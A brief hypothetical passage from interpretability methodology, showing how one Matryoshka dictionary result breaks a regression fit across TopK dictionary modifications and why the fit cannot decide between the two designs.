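Suppose the researchers also try a Matryoshka design, which lowers explained variance by 2 points but raises probing accuracy by 1.5. The line would have predicted a loss of 1.3 points. Adding this result to the other eight reduces R-squared from 0.92 to 0.37. The original fit could still be correct for modifications to TopK dictionaries in that language model and layer, but researchers could not use it to decide between TopK and Matryoshka.
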